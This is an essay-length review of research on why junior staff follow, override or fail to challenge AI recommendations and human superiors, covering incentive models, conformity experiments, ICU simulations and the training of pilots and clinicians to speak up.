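Even an employer that wants its staff to check the AI may find it expensive to motivate them. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the main result of a theoretical study by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School is that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an employer cannot see whether a reviewer has checked a case, only whether the case later goes wrong. It pays the reviewer w for each case that goes well and nothing for one that doesn't. Checking takes effort worth c to the reviewer and always catches an error, and the AI makes an error with probability e. A reviewer who checks gets w − c. A reviewer who approves the case unread gets w with probability 1 − e. Checking is worthwhile only if:

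w − c ≥ (1 − e)w, which means w ≥ c / e

If a check takes $1 worth of the reviewer's effort and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the employer has to pay at least $10 a case to make checking worthwhile. That minimum rises to $100 at an error rate of 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%, although the check takes no more effort. A reviewer who approves everything unread almost always gets away with it, so only a large sum at stake gives them a reason to check.

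If the employer could watch people checking, it could pay $1 for each check. Many people also check because they care about the patient or take pride in their work, which the formula leaves out. Wharton's summary acknowledges professional norms but says they are not enough on their own when AI rarely fails.

Employers seldom offer juniors anything like $100 a case. They tell juniors to check everything, but often judge them by how much they get through. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a junior who approves everything unread will look fast and accurate. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may rationally delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures. They argue that oversight is cheaper if an AI's weaknesses are predictable, because people then know which cases to check closely.

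An experiment with recruiters is often cited as evidence that people stop paying attention when AI is very good, but the recruiters deferred too little to benefit from the more accurate AI. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the tables in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's paper that they made the right choice 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. If they had accepted all of the more accurate AI's advice, they would have been right about 85% of the time, so they must have rejected a good deal of it, usually wrongly. They may still have put in less effort.

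### What limits on overriding prevent

Defenders of strict rules can reply that restrictions on overriding also stop bad overrides. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 90% of the time and a junior who is right 70%, the AI is right in 27 of their 34 disagreements. If the junior would otherwise override the AI in every disagreement, a ban prevents 27 mistakes and causes seven. An employer who knew these figures and had no one else to ask would be right to impose the ban.

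Research on people who could override an algorithm gives some support to a strict rule of following it, and not only for beginners. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Sele and Chugunova (2022) found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse. At the clothing chain Zara, managers who followed a system's advice on clearance prices increased clearance revenue by almost 6% in a pilot test, according to IESE Insight. That is weaker evidence for a strict rule, since managers could accept or override the advice, and those who followed it may have differed from the rest.

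Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found contrary evidence at a child-protection hotline, where a technical fault had caused a risk-assessment tool to show call workers some wrong scores. The workers' decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but the workers were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family and were free to use it. A ban on overriding the tool would have made them follow wrong scores even when they noticed the errors.

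The reply also defends some rules better than others. Beebe said she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. The approval rule can be defended on the same grounds as a ban, and it loses fewer right answers because it sends disputed cases to someone who knows more. In the example above, a senior who settled every disagreement raised the share of right answers to about 95%. The threat of discipline undermines this, because a junior can't tell in advance which seven of her 34 doubts are good. If the penalty is severe enough, she will keep all of them from the physician, including the one about the patient with leukaemia.

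Letting nurses override AI with approval helps only if someone is available to approve. Some nurses in the union's survey said AI had prompted them to act in ways they believed were against their patients' interests. Of these nurses, 34% said they could override the AI with permission from a physician or supervisor, and another 31% said they were not allowed to override it at all.

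## Do juniors believe the AI or only go along with it?

Melissa Beebe drew her patient's blood although she was sure the sepsis alert was wrong. Another nurse might have drawn it because she thought the alert was right. To reduce needless tests, an employer would have to teach that second nurse more about leukaemia, or about what the algorithm leaves out, whereas a nurse like Beebe already knows enough and needs a way to object that won't get her into trouble.

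The four explanations first differ on whether juniors believe the AI. If juniors defer because they lack knowledge or are in awe of the machine, we would expect them to believe its wrong recommendations as well as follow them. If they defer because they fear their superiors or a penalty, we would expect them to follow recommendations they privately think are wrong. Telling these apart requires measuring both what people think and what they do, which few AI researchers have done.

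### Wrong advice on easy tasks

One way to rule out ignorance as the reason people defer to an AI is to give them a task they can do perfectly by themselves. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, did this in four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks online. The workers classified simple images, and an AI gave them plainly wrong recommendations. The set-up borrows from classic conformity research, in which people hear a group agree on an obviously false answer before giving their own.

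According to AIMLAB, Zalmanson's laboratory at Tel Aviv University, between 19% and 26.5% of participants followed the wrong advice, depending on the study. *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, an earlier conference paper by Liel and Zalmanson (2023), covers three studies with 1,085 workers and reports that they followed it in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. The two ranges are hard to compare because one is a share of people and the other is a share of tasks. By either measure, people usually rejected the wrong advice, but in up to about a quarter of cases they followed it despite knowing the answer.

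Liel and Zalmanson also measured how uncomfortable the workers felt about disagreeing with the AI. They treat this discomfort as a sign of normative pressure, the pull to do what others seem to expect, whether or not one thinks they are right. Discomfort partially mediated the workers' reliance on wrong advice, meaning that it statistically accounted for some of that reliance, with the rest due to other causes, such as faith in the AI or inattention. Even the part linked to discomfort may not reflect normative pressure, because a worker who half suspects that the AI has detected something in the picture will also feel uneasy about contradicting it.

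Workers followed the wrong advice less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. Some of them had probably never believed the AI, since people who sincerely think an answer is right have no reason to drop it when more depends on it. Others may have looked at the picture more carefully.

In *When Algorithms Lead & Humans Follow*, a talk on an earlier version of the research with 1,449 workers, Zalmanson (2024) gave belief a larger role. In the main experiment, workers followed the AI because they thought algorithms had superior abilities, and they followed it more than identical advice from people. They also followed it more if they thought it might control their rewards or penalties, and even more when the researchers made that authority explicit. When the task was to read emotions in faces, which people consider less suitable for AI, workers followed the AI because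 of its apparent authority, not its apparent competence. So the same person may believe the AI on tasks they think it is good at and only go along with it on others.

Unlike a trainee doctor, these workers had no boss present and no career at stake, and they probably had little to lose beyond some pay. A trainee has much more reason to go along with the AI, which suggests that the studies understate how often people in a hierarchy do so. But a trainee's decisions affect patients, and the workers resisted bad advice better when they thought their decisions mattered.

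### Answers given aloud and in writing

A more direct method is to ask people for an answer in public and then again on paper. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, did this with 165 people in Russia, using moral dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. The others first heard answers that went against what most people consider right, either from six people on a video call who were working for the researchers or from what seemed to be an AI with a robotic voice. In one version, the supposed AI added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Each participant then answered aloud and filled in an individual form.

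People often agreed with the human group aloud and then wrote down a different answer, but they hardly ever did this with the AI. The written answer differed from the spoken one in 56.15% of cases among those who had heard the group, compared with 0.8% among those who had heard the AI without reasons and 2.6% among those who had heard it give reasons. One participant who had heard the AI without reasons explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

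The AI still influenced people. By the researchers' measure, the AI that gave reasons influenced them about as much as the human group did, and the AI that gave none influenced them less. If the measure is sound, the AI with reasons changed what people thought, while the group mostly changed what they said. But the researchers describe the measure confusingly, so the contrast between speech and writing is the firmer result.

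The experiment leaves out the person who matters most to juniors at work, a superior who chose the AI or would mind if they contradicted it. It is good evidence that a machine by itself rarely makes people say things they don't believe, but one backed by a head of department might. The dilemmas also have no agreed right answer, so participants had no error to catch. The written answers were not fully private either, since the researchers collected the forms.

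Two other experiments point towards belief. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on research by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 27% to 9% when people had AI advice, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. If participants had been going along reluctantly, their confidence should not have risen, and paying them for accuracy should have led them to give their real answers, but it barely helped. Without AI, these participants were right only about a quarter of the time, whereas Liel and Zalmanson's workers could do their task perfectly. People may well believe an AI when they can't judge the answer and only go along with it when they can.

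Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that belief in an AI can persist even when people see evidence against it. An AI told practising physicians which fictitious patients were highly sensitive to a treatment. In fact, all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians treated them one after another and saw results that were enough to expose the error, but they struggled to learn from them. The physicians were qualified, so this kind of belief is not limited to beginners.

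### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) compared junior and senior doctors in a setting closer to a real ward. They recruited 38 doctors in London and counted roughly half as junior, meaning they had less than five years' experience of intensive care. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a suite with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI's recommendation, chose again, and said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

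The researchers had made up the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they called for far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Juniors stopped 79% of the unsafe ones and seniors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (These two figures can't average 83%, so at least one of the three must be slightly off.) Seniority made a much larger difference to asking for help, with juniors wanting a second opinion in 70% of all cases and seniors in 28%. If a request for help counts as catching the error, juniors caught 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%.

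Most of these juniors neither believed the bad advice nor went along with it, which is more encouraging than most of the evidence about beginners. But the study's conditions made it easier to object. The juniors could ask for a second opinion by answering yes to a question, whereas on a night shift they can have to wake a consultant. Nobody hurried them, and the researchers had told them that the AI was untested on live patients, which made it acceptable to doubt it. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they are.

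The doctors seem to have caught the errors by comparing the AI's dose with the one they already had in mind. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 of them, only six of whom were senior. These doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen about 960 times when the advice was unsafe and 700 times when it was safe. They did not look noticeably more at the AI's explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient when the advice was unsafe, although with so few doctors the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

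Festor and colleagues measured weight on advice, as Logg and colleagues did, and found that it did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Some doctors may therefore have openly rejected an unsafe dose but still moved their own prescription towards it. That would be the reverse of going along with advice without believing it.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe dose but then allowed it. They probably weren't afraid of the nurse's rank, since a bedside nurse does not outrank a doctor. But nobody asked them privately afterwards what they thought, so the nurse may have convinced them, or they may have given in to end an awkward conversation. Two people are too few to show that juniors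 are easier to sway.

### What reader studies leave open

Most of the evidence that juniors defer more than seniors comes from reader studies such as Dratsch's mammography experiment, in which clinicians interpret images or reports with an AI's help. These studies can't settle whether juniors believe the AI or only go along with it. Experience and rank rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. No superior was present, so the beginners weren't deferring because somebody was watching them, but the studies also can't show how much more they would defer if somebody were. And each reader gives only one final answer. Some residents classified a breast case correctly but managed it as the AI implied, and nobody can tell from their answers whether they believed the AI or were only going along.

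*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that when clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation, professors reached the right diagnosis in 42% of cases and senior residents in 47%. The totals imply that junior residents were right in only 8 of 48 cases, or 17%. This is consistent with juniors deferring because they lack knowledge, since the least experienced readers were the worst at choosing when to resist. But the data don't show how many of them would have resisted with a professor nearby.

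The same data show that clinicians who change their answer aren't always deferring to the AI. After using it, they changed 46 correct first diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those cases, the AI had agreed with the first diagnosis, so the clinicians weren't following its recommendation when they changed it.

More experience does not always reduce the AI's influence, either. The London group's earlier experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive care doctors on written cases. AI advice changed their prescriptions significantly, but the researchers found no correlation between clinical experience and the decisions doctors made with its help.

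### A test with planted errors

A better test would be to plant errors in an AI's recommendations and record both what staff privately think of each recommendation and whether they openly object. A German team has run a similar test with a human superior in place of the AI.

In *Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?* (Do residents and nurses voice safety concerns?), St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues (2012) secretly told senior anaesthetists to make seven errors in front of their own residents and nurses during a simulated emergency. In one, the senior doctor ordered a muscle relaxant that could have killed the patient, whose potassium was already far too high. The researchers told the senior doctors to ignore hints but to correct themselves if anyone objected clearly. Afterwards, the researchers asked each team member which errors they had noticed.

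Three of the errors could be corrected only by speaking up. Staff noticed these in 66% of cases and raised them in 28%. The 28% may be a share of all cases or only of those where someone had noticed, but either way most of the noticed errors went unmentioned. When the researchers asked why, 37% of the participants had no explanation and only 12% cited the senior doctor's authority. People don't always know why they kept quiet, so the 12% may be too low. The 66% may be too high, because the researchers asked after revealing the purpose of the exercise, when people may be tempted to say they had noticed.

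In studies of AI, researchers could avoid that problem by collecting private answers at the time. This table uses invented figures to show how the results would work.

| Planted errors (invented figures) | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Privately spotted | 60% | 80% |
| Openly raised | 25% | 70% |
| Spotted but not raised | 35 points | 10 points |

The knowledge gap between juniors and seniors is 20 points. The juniors' silence gap, between the errors they spot and the errors they raise, is 35 points. A manager who saw only the open objections would know that juniors raise 25% of errors, but not whether they miss the rest or notice some and stay silent. The manager would see the same 25% if juniors had spotted only 30% of the errors, but then almost the whole problem would be a lack of knowledge.

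In the table's imaginary workplace, making it safer to object would help far more than teaching juniors to spot errors. Juniors raise 25 of every 60 errors they spot, or about 42%, and seniors raise 70 of every 80, or 87.5%. If training enabled juniors to spot as many errors as seniors but they stayed just as reluctant to mention them, they would raise 42% of 80, or about 33 of every 100 errors. If they still spotted only 60 but spoke up as readily as seniors, they would raise 87.5% of those, or about 53.

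For such a test to work, staff would have to trust that their private answers were anonymous, so the researchers would link the two sets of answers by code instead of by name. Most of the recommendations would have to be correct, so that the researchers could distinguish people who spot the planted errors from people who object to everything. Asking for a private judgement also makes people think harder, so the researchers should ask for it in only half of the cases, chosen at random, and check whether open objections are more common in that half.

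The private question should be about the patient or the loan, not the AI, because people's opinions of a system are a poor guide to how they use it. In Nagendran's study, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations.

The private answers still wouldn't show whether a junior missed an error because they didn't know enough or because the AI had persuaded them to drop a correct view. To separate the two, another group of juniors could judge the same cases without any AI. If they got 75% right (another invented figure), while those who saw the AI's wrong answers spotted only 60%, seeing those answers would have lowered accuracy by 15 points, so lack of knowledge would not be the whole problem.

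### Varying rank and skill separately

Even a large silence gap would not show that rank was the cause. Juniors might keep quiet because they fear a superior or a penalty, or because inexperience has made them unsure of what they have spotted. To find out which, researchers would have to vary rank and skill separately.

Researchers could study people who have experience but little authority. In St.Pierre's simulations, the nurses had worked for a median of 16 years, compared with 3.5 for the residents and 13 for the senior doctors, but had no authority over the doctors. However, nurses and doctors have different training and duties. A nurse may say nothing about a drug because she thinks choosing drugs is the doctor's job, rather than out of fear or ignorance.

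A cleaner test would randomly vary both what juniors of the same grade know about the system and who hears their answers. Half would get a short lesson on a weakness of the system, such as a sepsis tool's failure to account for kidney failure, and half would get a lesson on something irrelevant. Within each half, some would give their open answers to a senior doctor and others to a colleague of their own grade. If lack of knowledge is the obstacle, the relevant lesson should increase the number of errors that juniors privately spot, whoever is listening. If rank is the obstacle, juniors should object openly less often in front of a senior doctor, but their private judgements should stay the same.

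Nobody seems to have compared juniors' public and private answers when the advice comes from an AI. Venerina and colleagues compared public with private answers, but their study had no ranks. Festor and colleagues studied juniors and seniors but did not collect private answers.

Anaesthesia researchers have varied how superiors behave in experiments without AI, so the method is practical. PSNet's *Power and conflict* (2015) summarises an experiment in which a senior anaesthetist made wrong decisions in front of residents, following either a more hierarchical or a more inclusive script. PSNet's *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (2013) describes another, in which a supervisor ordered trainees to give blood to a patient who had explicitly refused it on religious grounds. Most obeyed, and most did not question the order even when the researchers had set up a non-hierarchical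 team. One simulated shift may be too short to undo habits trainees have acquired over years, so an experiment in which making the team less hierarchical made no difference would not prove that rank is harmless.

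## Does social pressure push people towards the AI or away from it?

If junior staff follow AI recommendations because they fear the people around them, they should follow the AI more when those people are watching. Participants did this in the laboratory experiment where managers cut the bonuses of anyone who overrode the AI. But an audience can also make people follow an AI less, even when they have nothing to gain by pleasing the audience.

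### A stranger who reviews how often you followed the AI

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) recruited 220 Americans online to identify 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, truck and oven. For each image, participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $7, plus a $5 bonus that depended only on whether their final answer was correct in one randomly chosen round.

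All participants ended with a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare them with the average participant. The others expected only to hear about the bonus.

Expecting the review lowered the share of rounds in which people switched to the AI's answer by 4.5 percentage points, from 44%, and lowered their final accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. Those rounds include many in which the AI agreed with them and they had nothing to decide. When it disagreed, expecting the review cut switching from 79% to about 72%. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so the loss came from rejecting good advice. People lost about six correct answers for every ten recommendations that the review led them to turn down.

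People under review still accepted most of the advice, so the effect is modest. But the pressure was also mild, since it came from a stranger they would never meet again, who described the review in neutral terms. Of the 110 people who expected the review, 42 felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the other group. Those expecting review were also less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI (38 people, compared with 55). Some of them may therefore have knowingly rejected advice they privately thought was right, which is the opposite of going along with advice they privately doubted.

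It is less clear what they were afraid of. Almog suggests that someone who always follows an AI may look lazy or seem to contribute little, while someone who rarely follows it may look resistant to technology. The promised comparison with other participants may also have mattered, because people who assumed that others used the AI less than they did could have cut back just to look normal.

None of these participants was a junior employee trying to impress a boss. An exploratory analysis found no significant difference between people under 40 and older people, but it did find that the drop came from the roughly 84 participants who were not white, while white participants did not respond to the review. That group is too small to support strong conclusions. If the pattern is real, though, people who expect others to judge them harshly may be the most sensitive to being watched, and that could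 include junior staff.

A manager could do this kind of review at work quite easily. Almog points out that AI recommendations leave a lasting record, whereas a colleague's advice in a meeting is hard to trace.

### Managers who distrust employees for using AI

People who worry that using AI will make them look bad are often right. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker tested this in six studies published in The Leadership Quarterly in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the game most of them used.

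The researchers first paid people to write a social media post promoting a research platform and to report how many minutes it took. Detection software then classified each post as the writer's own work, AI-generated or plagiarised. Next, the researchers matched these writers with real managers, who played their supervisors. The managers saw the software's classification but not the posts, and had to decide whether to rely on the reported time or pay to check it.

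The first study involved 392 managers with an average of ten and a half years' supervisory experience. They had a 68% chance of relying on someone who had written the post unaided, compared with 24% for someone who had used AI and 11% for someone who had plagiarised.

The drop from 68% to 24% is striking, but the payoffs may exaggerate the change in what managers believed. A manager who relied on an honest report earned $1.50, one who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing, and one who checked earned $1.00. If q is the chance that the report is honest, relying on it pays better than checking when:

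1.50 × q > 1.00, which means q > 2/3

A manager who cares only about the money should rely on an employee who seems 70% likely to be honest but check one who seems 60% likely to be, so small doubts about AI users could have produced a large drop in reliance.

The managers also had a particular reason to doubt these reports, because a chatbot can write a post in seconds, which leaves its user more room to exaggerate the time spent. A manager might sensibly check such a report without thinking less of the person's judgement. But the loss of trust also appeared in questionnaires, and it remained after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the employee was. It appeared however important the task was, and even among managers who used AI themselves. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that other researchers found much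 the same in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who tended to trust people less if they admitted using AI.

According to Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew article *מחקר* (Study, 2026), managers penalised AI use even when the organisation allowed it. The penalty stopped being statistically significant only when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI, and even then a smaller penalty may have remained.

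The managers in Meyers' game were judging different behaviour from the managers who cut bonuses for overriding the AI, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. In the bonus experiment, the employee ignored an AI recommendation that was part of the job, while in Meyers' game the employee had handed the job to an AI. A nurse who follows a sepsis alert is closer to the bonus experiment, because the hospital supplied the alert and expects her to respond to it. A junior analyst who pastes a chatbot's draft into a report is closer to Meyers' game.

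Managers may also trust AI more than they trust the people who use it. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey in which Charter questioned 5,002 workers, all of them AI users. One in three of those who were managers or executives said they trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of the rest. The answers are self-reported, but they don't support the idea that juniors are especially trusting of AI. They also suggest that many juniors report to someone who trusts AI more than they do.

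### When the AI is the boss

So far the AI has been a tool, and people have done the judging. If authority came simply from holding a position of power, people should obey an AI supervisor as much as a human one.

Four experiments with a total of 1,701 participants tested this with unethical orders. In the first, participants imagined being human resources officers at a company that had to cut salaries. They proposed a cut for a personal assistant with a two-year-old child. Their supervisor, either an AI or a human, then ordered a cut of $4,151, out of a maximum of $5,000, on the grounds that single parents take more days off. Participants knew that this supervisor would evaluate their performance and influence their promotion and pay.

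People complied less with the AI supervisor than with the human one, and the result held when the researchers repeated the test with real money at stake. Both supervisors had the same formal power, so that cannot explain the difference. People seem to have complied less partly because they thought the AI had less of a mind, meaning less ability to feel and plan. This result goes against the idea that a machine acquires a superior's authority as soon as an employer gives it the position. But the order was plainly unfair, whereas a mistaken dose or credit rating looks much like a correct one, so people might not resist it in the same way.

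Lower trust might also play a part, since Li and Bitterly (2025) found that workers trust AI managers less than human ones. But people do not resist everything an AI boss decides. In six experiments run from Hong Kong, Chao and Choi asked more than 2,500 participants, including business students in Asia and working adults from the United States and elsewhere, to imagine being interns or employees in a dispute at work. In one scenario a colleague had taken credit for their work, and in another they had caused an accident. A manager or an AI system then decided whether they would get a bonus or promotion.

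People thought an unfavourable decision was fairer if an AI had made it than if a person had, and they were less inclined to question or appeal the AI's decision. They saw the AI as unemotional and therefore impartial. The difference disappeared once the researchers reminded them that algorithms often reproduce human biases. When the decision was in their favour, people thought it equally fair whether it came from an AI or a person.

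This form of deference has little to do with fear. It could matter a good deal to juniors, who are often subject to decisions about shifts, ratings and promotions, and who might accept an unfair one because an AI seems impartial. But the participants were judging imagined decisions about themselves, and a nurse who accepts a poor performance score from an AI might still object to its advice about a patient.

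A third line of research is about whether people speak up to an AI boss. *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, a preprint based on three experiments with written scenarios, found that people were more willing to raise ideas and concerns with an algorithmic leader than with a human one on tasks that called for reasoning, but not on tasks that involved emotions. People expected the algorithm to be fairer, and those who expected fairness felt psychologically safer and were more willing to speak. What people say they would do in a scenario may differ from what they do at work, where comments typed into a system can go unread.

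All three sets of results could come from the belief that a machine has no feelings or motives. People who believe this don't need to spare the AI's feelings when they disobey it or raise a concern, and they have no reason to suspect it of spite when it refuses them a bonus. But Chao and Choi's participants were less willing to challenge an AI, while the preprint's participants were more willing to speak to one, probably because the two groups were doing different things. Appealing against a decision means arguing that the decision-maker was unfair, while suggesting a better way to do a task does not. A junior who objects that an AI has misread a scan is doing something in between, which neither set of experiments covers.

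### Using the machine to contradict a colleague

An AI might also help juniors to object to other people, since they can cite its readings instead of relying on their own opinion. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Human-AI teaming* (2023), a study of 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. The staff worked in 45 teams of four to diagnose and treat a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that analysed the patient's breathing and adjusted its support automatically. All the staff had used it for at least six months.

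The researchers filmed the teams and recorded what people did immediately after consulting the ventilator or a colleague. They counted someone as speaking up when they voiced doubt about what a teammate was saying or doing. In one example, a team member rejects a diagnosis of fluid pressing on the heart, partly because the ventilator shows breaths that are far too shallow.

People who had just consulted the ventilator were more likely than chance to speak up next, but only in the better-performing half of the teams. After asking a colleague for information, people in both halves were less likely than chance to speak up. Bienefeld and colleagues had expected speaking on behalf of a machine to carry less risk of personal blame, and the results for the better-performing teams fit that idea.

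The study is observational, so it cannot show that consulting the AI caused anyone to speak up. Skilled teams may have been better at reading the ventilator and so found more to object to. Someone who already doubted the diagnosis may also have checked the ventilator before saying so. The result for colleagues may be even weaker evidence, because a question to a colleague is usually followed by an answer. Although the better teams spoke up more often after consulting the AI, they did not speak up significantly more often overall.

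Nobody in the study was contradicting the AI, either. The study compared better and worse teams rather than juniors and seniors, so it also doesn't show whether low-ranking members gained most from having a reading to point to. If a machine's support does make it easier for juniors to challenge a superior, they may find it harder to object when the machine sides with the superior.

### Afraid to say "I don't know"

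Some pressure to use AI comes from colleagues who expect people to have consulted it already. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) describes a survey by Use.ai of 10,417 working adults in North America, Europe, Australia and Latin America. Use.ai presumably paid for the survey, since the article names no other sponsor. Of the respondents, 56% said AI had made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something at work. About half said managers and colleagues expected them to have asked AI before asking a person (49%), and 37% had pretended to know something in the past six months.

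Admitting uncertainty felt riskier to 71% of workers aged 18 to 29, compared with 44% of those aged 45 and over. The survey's explanation is plausible, although age is only a rough guide to rank or experience. Younger workers are still proving themselves, and asking a question that AI could have answered may make them look unprepared. The figures do not show that AI made them more afraid, because nobody asked the same people before AI arrived.

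Harjinder Gill, who studies trust in organisations at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter that newcomers are also less able to spot an AI's mistakes. A colleague might catch an error they miss, but juniors who are too embarrassed to ask lose that check.

The same junior may be embarrassed to ask a colleague and afraid to admit using AI, and could avoid both problems by using the AI secretly. None of these studies measured how often people do that, but it would make errors harder to catch, because a supervisor cannot check work for an AI's mistakes without knowing that an AI was involved.

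### Do people move towards what their audience rewards?

The findings may differ because the effect of an audience on deference depends on what that audience rewards. People would follow the AI if their manager punishes overrides, but avoid it or hide that they use it if their manager thinks AI users are lazy.

The bonus experiment fits well, and so does a case in *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). A large medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees sent just enough to reach the target, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and about nine-tenths of that fall came from repeated or irrelevant queries. Employees had been meeting the target, which doesn't mean they believed the AI or acted on its advice.

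Almog cites research by Grimon and Mills (2025) on child protection workers deciding whether to investigate families. Their managers encouraged them to consult an AI tool in team meetings and trained them to understand what they knew that the tool did not. The workers and the tool together made better decisions, which is uncommon in such research. The encouragement may have removed the stigma of using the tool, but the training alone could have produced the improvement.

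Meyers' finding about company policy shows that what managers reward can change with the organisation's stated position, but it doesn't show that employees then change how they use AI.

The explanation fits Almog's own experiment only if most participants guessed that the reviewer would disapprove of relying on the AI, since nobody told them what he would like. If they had followed the AI more, one could just as easily have said that they expected him to approve. To test the idea, researchers could tell one group that the reviewer admires people who make good use of AI, and another that he admires people who think for themselves. Compared with people who expect no review, the first group should follow the AI more and the second should follow it less. If both groups followed it less, being reviewed would matter more than the reviewer's preferences.

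Rewards from an audience explain the experiments with AI bosses least well. In the salary experiment, the AI and human supervisors had the same power to reward obedience, yet people obeyed the AI less, perhaps because they doubted it would penalize them for refusing. Chao and Choi's reminder about bias removed people's extra willingness to accept bad news from an AI. It changed their belief about the machine without changing what anyone would reward. Audience rewards also don't easily explain why some crowd-workers felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI when no colleague could see them.

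A junior can also be watched by more than one person, as Adam Hart was when the charge nurse and a physician disagreed about the fluids. A study that counted overrides across a hospital might find that being watched made no difference on average, because some seniors pushed their juniors towards the AI and others pushed them away from it. To detect either effect, researchers would have to record what each senior thinks of the system.

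## Does teaching people to speak up work?

Airlines have for decades taught juniors how to object and seniors how to listen, and many hospitals have copied them. This training is an obvious remedy if juniors keep quiet because they fear their superiors. Some of it gets more people to speak up, at least in simulations, but it is much less certain that it prevents accidents or injuries. It can also do little about mistakes that nobody has noticed, which are common when people work with machines.

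### What crews practise

Crew resource management grew out of accidents such as United 173. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA paper by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes how the training changed. The first classroom seminars borrowed from business schools and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots did not much like them, and it was hard to tell whether changes in attitude carried over to the cockpit. Over about two decades, airlines shifted to teaching behaviour that instructors can see and grade, which crews now practise in full flight simulators alongside their technical skills.

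One such routine is "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot says what they are about to do ("I intend to turn right"), a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. The trainee on Asiana 214 skipped the first step when he changed the autopilot mode. Because the routine makes checking a superior an ordinary duty, a first officer can do it without being insolent.

The training also teaches crews that everyone will make errors and that the team's job is to correct them in time. Earlier generations of pilots had to appear nearly perfect, and admitting an error hurt them socially and professionally.

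### Set phrases for objecting

A superior can easily dismiss a hint, so trainers have devised several short scripts for what junior staff should say next when their first attempt fails.

In aviation, the two-challenge rule ends with the subordinate taking the controls. A nurse usually can't take over from a surgeon, so the hospital version has a different last step. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes it in *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*. A person whose concern is ignored must voice it at least twice, and the listener must acknowledge it. If the answer is still unacceptable, the person goes to a supervisor, then further up the chain of command if necessary, and tells the whole team that they have asked for more input. AHRQ advises keeping the rule for situations where someone may be at high risk of harm.

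AHRQ's example involves a misleading record rather than an AI. A care-home resident has just had a tooth out, and a nurse has said that she needs soft food. An aide stops a kitchen worker who is delivering an ordinary meal. He tells the aide she is wrong, because the menu card lists a "regular diet". Her information is more recent than the card, so when she explains about the dentist, he takes the tray back to ask his supervisor.

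Another script escalates the objection in four steps. The junior asks a question (probe), points out what looks wrong (alert), says that the plan should change (challenge) and finally acts to prevent the harm (emergency action). The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) lists a similar script, in which staff ask a question, request a change, state a concern and then use the chain of command.

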